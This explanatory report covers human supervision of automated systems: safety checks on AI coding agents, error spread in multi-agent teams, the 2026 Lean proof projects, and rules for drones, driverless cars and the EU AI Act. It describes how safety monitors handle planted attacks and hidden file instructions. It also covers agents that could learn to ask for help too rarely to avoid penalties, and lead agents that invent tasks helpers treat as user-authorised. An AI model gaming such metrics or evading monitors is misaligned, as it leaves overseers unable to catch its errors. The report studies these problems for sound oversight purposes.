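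Cursor and Anthropic also give their checks different information. Cursor's check can open files before it decides, which helps if a command runs a script whose contents matter. Anthropic's check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files it has read, so neither a persuasive explanation nor instructions an attacker has hidden in a file can influence it. But this may also hide where the agent got a detail, such as the name of a job it is about to cancel. Gomes and McPeak tested Cursor's check on 6,122 labelled actions and on artificial dangers, but they don't publish how many dangerous actions it missed.

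Anthropic has since improved its check with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that planted attacks in records of real coding work. The share of attacks that got through fell from 12 to 7 per cent. These attacks were designed to be hard to catch, so the figure does not give the miss rate in ordinary use.

Among everyday sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment with 1,053 testers, in which the check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. But Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If users follow this advice, manual sessions will include more work in which a mistake does serious damage.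 The comparison also leaves out every session that the safety systems did not flag.

### Agents that supervise other agents

When a lead agent assigns work, its helpers may be unable to tell which instructions reflect the user's wishes. A helper receives the lead's instruction where a user's message would normally appear, so a task that the lead invented looks as if the user authorised it. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the lead assigns it and can refuse it. It checks again when the helper returns its results, but then it only adds a warning.

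Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes how one group gradually reduced its involvement in its agents' work. The group's manager had taken over a large backlog of coding work. One set of agents sorted the backlog by difficulty, and another wrote code for the easy and medium items. At first, people reviewed every decision the agents made and marked the ones that needed human input. They then taught the agents to bring them only decisions of that kind. Some teams at Anthropic have an agent whose only job is to decide what to pass up to people and what to combine into one message.

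If an agent combines ten questions into one message instead of sending them separately, it interrupts the user 90 per cent less often, but the user has the same ten questions to answer. Combining them may still save effort, because the user has to catch up with the work only once.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line program over nearly 2,000 sessions without active human intervention. The largest examples of teams working this way come from mathematics.

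### People in the proof projects of 2026

Three projects in 2026 used teams of agents to rewrite famous proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Two covered Fermat's Last Theorem, and one covered the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages.

| Project | Agents | Time | Part played by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, first run | Dozens | 11 days | Stated the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities |
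| Fermat, second run | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | Prepared a list of statements, then did not steer |
| Finite simple groups | Dozens | 24 days | Directed the agents and consulted experts |

In the first Fermat run, in August, Anthropic limited its mathematical input to occasional high-level instructions from one researcher, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

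Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The researchers then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that records which statements depend on which and what remains to be proved. This move was probably the most important human intervention in the project, but it happened between attempts, so a log of the successful run would not include it.

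*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the second run, one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced the proof without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. They shared notes and claimed tasks through a database. About every 90 minutes, a program reminded the lead of the remaining time and encouraged it to keep going, for a total of 19 messages. The same messages from a person would count as 19 interventions. An automated check examined every command and file edit before it ran.

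The second run took about a ninth as long as the first, but its agents used a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove, an outline of the proof and 47 smaller results from the first run. People had done part of the supervision in advance by deciding how to divide the proof. Earlier trials needed more attention because more than half of the 100-agent runs on a single shared machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power, and the researchers had to stop or restart them.

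Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) says that the company's engineers and mathematicians "directed" the agents, which could mean anything from a weekly meeting to constant steering. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors, eight of them for mathematics. They also gave the agents an initial plan. The list doesn't show how many hours each person worked, or whether they spent that time guiding agents or building tools, so having 31 people for dozens of agents doesn't necessarily mean close supervision.

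Axiom does identify one kind of problem that needed expert judgement. The work exposed 34 noteworthy departures from the published proof. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, whose published argument relied on a false claim. Huxiu reports that Axiom worked with two specialists, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, on a new theorem that closed the gap. This resembles Garicano's hierarchy, in which the rarest problems go to the people who know most.

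### What a proof checker settles

Lean checks whether a proof is correct without human input. The first Fermat run used about 29,500 smaller theorems. At five minutes per proof, checking them by hand would have taken nearly 2,500 hours, or 28 people working eight-hour days for the full 11 days. The project needed only occasional comments from one researcher because Lean automated the most common decision, whether a proof was correct.

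Lean cannot check whether a statement is worth proving, or whether it means what a mathematician intended. The agents therefore reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them. On the last morning, one agent approved a lemma that was false as written. Another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. That evening, after yet another agent objected, a reviewing agent found that it had approved a different false lemma.

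Such mistakes could waste days of work, but they could not make the final theorem false. Lean would not accept a proof of a false lemma, so anything that depended on it would have remained unfinished. Most office work has no such check. If an agent puts a wrong sales figure into a market report, other agents can build a finished and convincing document on it. The Fermat team needed little help mainly because Lean checked its proofs, so its record is not a good reason to leave a team doing office work unsupervised.

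### How errors spread between agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025) tests how a team's structure affects its errors. It compares single agents with several kinds of team, using models from three families. In an independent team, the agents work separately and nobody checks their results before they are combined. In a centralised team, a lead agent checks the helpers' reasoning before the results are combined. In a decentralised team, the agents debate as equals. A hybrid team has a lead, but the helpers can also communicate with each other.

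The study calculated error-amplification factors, which compare a team's errors with those of a single agent. The factor was 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones, so having a lead agent check the work cut it by about three quarters. But coordination added an overhead of 285 per cent in centralised teams and 515 per cent in hybrid ones, and the two types did not differ in performance by a statistically significant amount.

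*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) offers a simple model of the same effect. Suppose that n agents each make an error with probability p, that the errors are independent, and that one surviving error spoils the result. The team then fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten agents and p at 5 per cent, the team fails 40 per cent of the time, or eight times as often as one agent. If a lead catches three quarters of the errors, the team fails about 12 per cent of the time. In this model, the factor by which a team multiplies one agent's failure rate can never exceed the number of agents, so a factor of 17.2 would require at least 18 agents. The measured factors may therefore reflect more than the chance of failure, and the ratio between them is easier to interpret than either factor alone.

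A lead agent doesn't always stop errors from spreading, however. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that errors quickly reached every agent when they passed through a hub. It modelled their spread like an infection, with one rate at which an error passes between connected agents and another at which agents recover. The fitted rate of spread was 0.67 in teams built around a hub and 0.37 in decentralised ones. No agents recovered in the hub teams, compared with about 2.5 per cent per round in the decentralised teams.

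The two results are compatible if the effect of an error depends on where it starts. A lead can stop a helper's mistake, but all the helpers may follow a mistake the lead makes. Suppose a lead has ten helpers, each with a 5 per cent chance of error, and catches three quarters of their errors. On average, 0.125 faulty pieces of work per job get through. If the lead also gives all ten a wrong instruction in 2 per cent of jobs, that adds 0.2 faulty pieces per job, so the lead's mistakes account for more of the faulty work that gets through, even though the lead makes mistakes less often than any helper.

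*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) tests six team structures, including hierarchies, debates and voting, and three single-agent arrangements by planting an error either at one agent or in information that many agents share. The distinction matters for supervisors because a shared error can make all the agents agree, and agreement may look like confirmation.

Combining several answers also helps less when their errors share a cause. In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), errors built up about twice as much in a chain, where each agent works from the previous one's answer, as in teams that averaged four agents' answers at each step. This is the expected result for independent errors, since averaging four of them halves their typical size. But if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because all four agents ran on the same model, they would build up only about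 1.3 times as much in the chain as in the teams.

Teams can lose correct information as well as spread errors. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) tracked marked pieces of information through teams of agents. With GPT-4.1 mini, an old and small model, 96 to 100 per cent survived when agents could contact each other directly, 78 per cent survived in a branching tree, and 50 per cent survived where several lines of work converged. A lead agent that combines many helpers' reports is in a similar position, and may drop a warning that a person should see while summarising. The person would then receive one request fewer.

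A team of equals is still not clearly better. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must deal with one another as lasting peers without a clear hierarchy.

### How many requests reach a person

The chain model multiplies each supervisor's span by the share of requests passed up. With automated checks, a developer can give every agent its own check, so the machine tier need not have a queue. The person at the top still does, and the number of requests that arrive there is

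requests per hour = agents × checked actions per agent per hour × share blocked × share of blocks passed up

Suppose that 1,000 agents each make 60 checked actions an hour and the check blocks 4 per cent, as Cursor's does. The supervisor would face 2,400 blocks an hour. If each takes a minute to review, the supervisor can handle only 42 an hour within the 70 per cent workload limit, so the machines must settle more than 98 per cent without help. Ten agents would produce only 24 blocks an hour, and the supervisor could review them all.

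Limits designed for one agent can also overload the supervisor of a large team. At Anthropic's rate of mistaken blocks, an agent making 60 checked actions an hour would take about 83 hours to reach the limit of 20 blocks, so a person supervising one agent would rarely notice it. A person supervising 1,000 such agents would get about 12 handovers an hour, even if no agent had done anything wrong. The handovers might also arrive together. If a lead agent told hundreds of helpers to use a forbidden folder, they would all hit the same block within minutes.

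Anyone who wants to apply this formula to a real product has to guess most of the terms. Neither Anthropic nor Cursor gives the number of checked actions per session, the share of blocks that reach a person, or what people decide when asked in their accounts of these checks. Waymo has a senior response team but does not publish how often cases reach it. The missing figures for the large teams of agents include how often helpers turn to the lead and how many hours people spent guiding the work.

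The number of harmful actions that a check allows in ordinary use would be harder to obtain, even for a company that wanted to publish it. If one in 10,000 allowed actions were harmful, a reviewer who read 1,000 of them at random would have a 90 per cent chance of finding none. At that rate, a team of 1,000 agents, each taking 60 checked actions an hour, would carry out about six harmful actions an hour.

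## What laws and official guidance require of supervisors

Governments may limit how many machines one person can control, require that a person be able to step in, set standards for remote staff, or make companies report failures. None of the rules described here limits the number of interventions per hour or per mile, so they affect intervention rates only indirectly. Some would work much better than others if machines became more capable or requests for help suddenly surged.

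### How many machines one person may control

Under Part 107 of the US aviation rules, which covers small drones, one person may fly only one drone at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. The limit applies whether the pilot steers by hand or watches an automatic survey flight.

The FAA has proposed rules, called Part 108, for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. According to AirData's *Part 108*, a flight coordinator would monitor flights in real time and intervene when needed, and could oversee several aircraft at once, while an operations supervisor would have the final say on safety. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025 and has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the rule was still under federal review on 3 December.

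A ratio of supervisors to aircraft is easy to enforce because an inspector can count both, but the right ratio is hard to choose. It depends on how often each drone needs help, and a new version might need one minute of help every hour instead of every half hour.

| Drones per person | Average workload | Longest wait if all ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1, old version | 3% | None |
| 20, old version | 67% | 19 minutes |
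| 40, new version | 67% | 39 minutes |

Doubling the limit from 20 drones to 40 when the new version arrives is safe only if that version also handles storms better, which a regulator can't judge from average workload or performance. If a storm made every drone need help at once, the last one would wait twice as long as under the old limit, and many small drones would run out of battery before getting help. A limit of one drone per person avoids the queue, but it leaves each pilot with so little to do that they may not notice a problem.

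### A person who is able to intervene

As adopted in 2024, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must let supervisors understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article does not set how often supervisors should do these things. One stricter provision applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, and generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

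Article 14 does not apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), the obligations for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed these obligations, gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason. Those standards will probably do much to define what "effectively" means in practice.

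Many supervised machines will fall outside Article 14. Cooley notes that the same amendment leaves AI in machinery mainly to separate machinery rules. An agent that writes code for a shop's website would probably not count as high-risk either.

Suppose a bank's AI system decides 1,000 loan applications a day, and a clerk can reverse any of them. If the system starts making half as many bad decisions, the clerk might reverse half as many as before, or might stop checking and reverse almost none. The clerk has the same power to intervene in both cases. If 5,000 applications arrive in one day, the clerk can still reverse any decision, but has 6 seconds for each instead of 29. The bank could argue that it still complies, and a regulator could reply that nobody can oversee a loan effectively in six seconds. The Patriot operators also had the power to intervene, but only 15 seconds to veto a launch.

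### Who answers, from where and how fast

California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7* sets separate requirements for the remote drivers of driverless vehicles and for remote assistants, who only give advice. Its *Order to Adopt Article 3.8* applies the same requirements to vehicles in commercial service.

| Requirement | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Driving licence | Held for three years, with a nearly clean record | Valid licence |
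| State permit | Yes | No |
| Certificate for each type of task or request | Yes | Yes |
| Company must assess the risk of fatigue | Yes | No |

The California DMV had also proposed permits for remote assistants. It dropped the proposal after companies objected that assistants don't drive, and it accepted that permits would be a burden because these workers change jobs often. The different treatment of fatigue is harder to defend, because an assistant who answers questions all day could easily be more tired than a remote driver who moves a car twice a shift.

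A company must describe how it assigns requests and decides how many assistants need to be available, but the rules set no number of cars per assistant. A company can therefore easily revise its staffing if better cars need help less often. How well this approach handles a surge in requests depends on the company's planning, and the rules do not explicitly require companies to plan for one. However, the DMV can restrict the size of a company's fleet if public safety requires it.

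Requiring assistants to hold certificates improves their answers but can make cars wait longer. If 1,000 cars asked about dark traffic signals at the same moment and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 assistants could clear the queue in about seven minutes. If only half of them had the right certificate, it would take about 14 minutes.

California also sets two response times, announced by the state's DMV in April 2026. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and must direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. The two-minute rule should remain workable as fleets grow, because software can send one instruction to every car. The 30-second rule addresses failures such as one during the 2025 power cut, when a San Francisco dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. But neither rule limits how long a car waits for advice, so a company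 could answer every firefighter within 30 seconds while its cars blocked junctions for ten minutes.

To test or deploy cars without a driver, a company must tell the DMV what triggers a car's request for help, how long staff take to respond, and the average and maximum transmission delays. It does not have to report how many requests its cars send.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving makes some requests to supervisors unavoidable. A car that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule must bring itself to a safe state and propose a manoeuvre, and a person called the technical supervisor decides whether to approve it. If a fleet met 100 blocked lanes a day where the only way past was over a solid line, it would send 100 requests a day. Better driving software would not reduce that number, because the cars would still need permission to cross the line. If a flood blocked hundreds of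 lanes at once, the cars would stand still until a supervisor answered.

The US has no comparable federal standards for remote staff. In March 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he was working on a bill to regulate their location, their qualifications and the transmission delay between them and the cars, and to require reports. A location rule would affect Waymo most, since half of its remote workforce is overseas. Waymo reports an average one-way delay of 250 milliseconds for those workers and 150 for US workers. A legal maximum of 200 milliseconds would therefore rule out the overseas staff unless Waymo found a faster connection.

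It is unclear how much that would improve safety. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey concedes that no research has established what delay makes remote advice, as opposed to remote driving, dangerous. In a surge of requests, the wait for an adviser would be thousands of times longer than the transmission delay. The case for requiring a US licence is stronger, because an adviser who doesn't know local traffic law can give a wrong answer regardless of the delay.

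### What companies must report

The reports that replaced California's disengagement counts cover system failures and immobilised vehicles, but not remote advice. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company then has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

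Reports of this kind remain useful as machines improve, as long as companies also report distance. If a company's cars fail half as often per mile but drive twice as far, the number of failures stays the same, but regulators can see the improvement from the mileage. Regulators also need the time of each event, because a monthly total can hide a surge. Sixty immobilised cars in a month could mean two a day, which is a nuisance, or 60 on one evening, which could block fire engines.

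### The dispute over approvals and disclosure

Supporters of fixed approvals, ratios and disclosure want rules that an outsider can check. An inspector can count pilots or look for a record of approval far more easily than judge whether somebody was paying attention. A ratio also stops a company from saving money on staff it will need only in an emergency. Senator Markey's office supports disclosure, arguing that the public can't assess claims about self-driving cars without knowing how often people help the cars. Markey has a duty to scrutinise the industry, but he also gains attention from what he reveals about it.

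Anthropic opposes rules that would make people approve every action an AI agent takes. In its February 2026 study, quoted in jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, the company writes that such requirements "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* adds that users sometimes tune out repeated approval prompts. The company prefers to let users approve a plan, or set permissions by type of action, so that an agent might read a calendar freely but need approval to send an invitation.

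Anthropic's own experiment, in which most testers approved a dangerous command, supports this view. The company also has a commercial interest in it, because an agent that waits for approval before every step is worth less to customers.

This is a strong argument against requiring approval for every action, but a much weaker one against requiring it for a few. Fewer than 1 per cent of agents' actions appear irreversible, so if only those needed approval, a supervisor would review about eight requests a day from an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day. The experiment doesn't show how people would treat eight unusual requests a day, because its testers saw the dangerous command among routine ones.

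Requiring approvals can also be useful because it slows the agent down. If each approval takes ten seconds, an agent can take at most 360 actions an hour, which limits the damage from a mistaken instruction even if nobody reads the prompts. But a speed limit in the software would do the same without taking up anyone's time.

When every action must be approved, supervisors also spend more time for each mistake they could catch as machines improve. An agent that makes half as many mistakes still needs as many approvals, and more if it works faster. If 100 agents requested approval at once, one person taking ten seconds per request would need about 17 minutes to answer them all. Even if the delay were harmless, the person would be under pressure to answer faster.

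Driverless-car companies object to publishing their request rates because they consider the rates trade secrets and poor measures of performance. Commercial secrecy is a weak reason to keep the rates from a regulator, since the California DMV already receives confidential business information. The DMV says exemptions in the state's public records law protect this material, and its outside experts must sign confidentiality agreements.

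The complaint that request rates measure performance badly deserves more weight, because a bad measure can change how companies build their machines.

### How a target for few interventions can backfire

Suppose a company scores each version of its software. Every request for help costs one point, and every error that somebody discovers costs 20. Let p be the chance that the software would be wrong without help, and d the chance that somebody would discover the error. If the person who answers is always right, the software gets a better score by asking only when

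20 × d × p > 1

If people find every error, the software scores best by asking whenever its chance of being wrong is above 5 per cent. If they find only one error in four, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. If the company then doubles the penalty for requests to meet a target, the threshold rises to 40 per cent. The best-scoring software would then guess even when it had a one-in-three chance of being wrong. The records would show fewer requests but would leave out most of the extra errors.

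This can happen unintentionally if developers keep whichever version interrupts people less. Customers also press for fewer interruptions. Anthropic writes that an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful. The company says it counters this pressure by putting its model in ambiguous situations during training and rewarding it for pausing instead of assuming.

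California's decision to leave remote advice out of its reports may have the benefit of giving makers a reason to let their cars ask for help early. A maker's reported failures include cases where a car gets stuck and a person has to retrieve it, but not requests for help. If a federal law made companies publish their request rates, people would probably rank companies by them, as they once did with disengagements, and makers would have a reason to discourage requests.

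A fairer measure would also count the times a machine should have requested help but did not. Suppose two machines face the same 200 difficult situations, and each needs help in 100 of them. The first requests help in 150 situations, including 95 where it needs it. The second requests help in only 60, and needs it in all of them. A target of few requests would favour the second machine, although it missed 40 of the cases where it needed help and the first missed five.

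No standard test of this kind exists for AI agents. Anthropic says companies use their own methods to check how reliably agents signal uncertainty, and nobody verifies the results independently. It suggests that bodies such as NIST, the US standards agency, maintain shared tests. Any such test would have to penalise a machine for unnecessary requests, such as the cautious machine's 55, though less heavily than for failures to ask when it should. Otherwise, a machine could get full marks by asking about everything.
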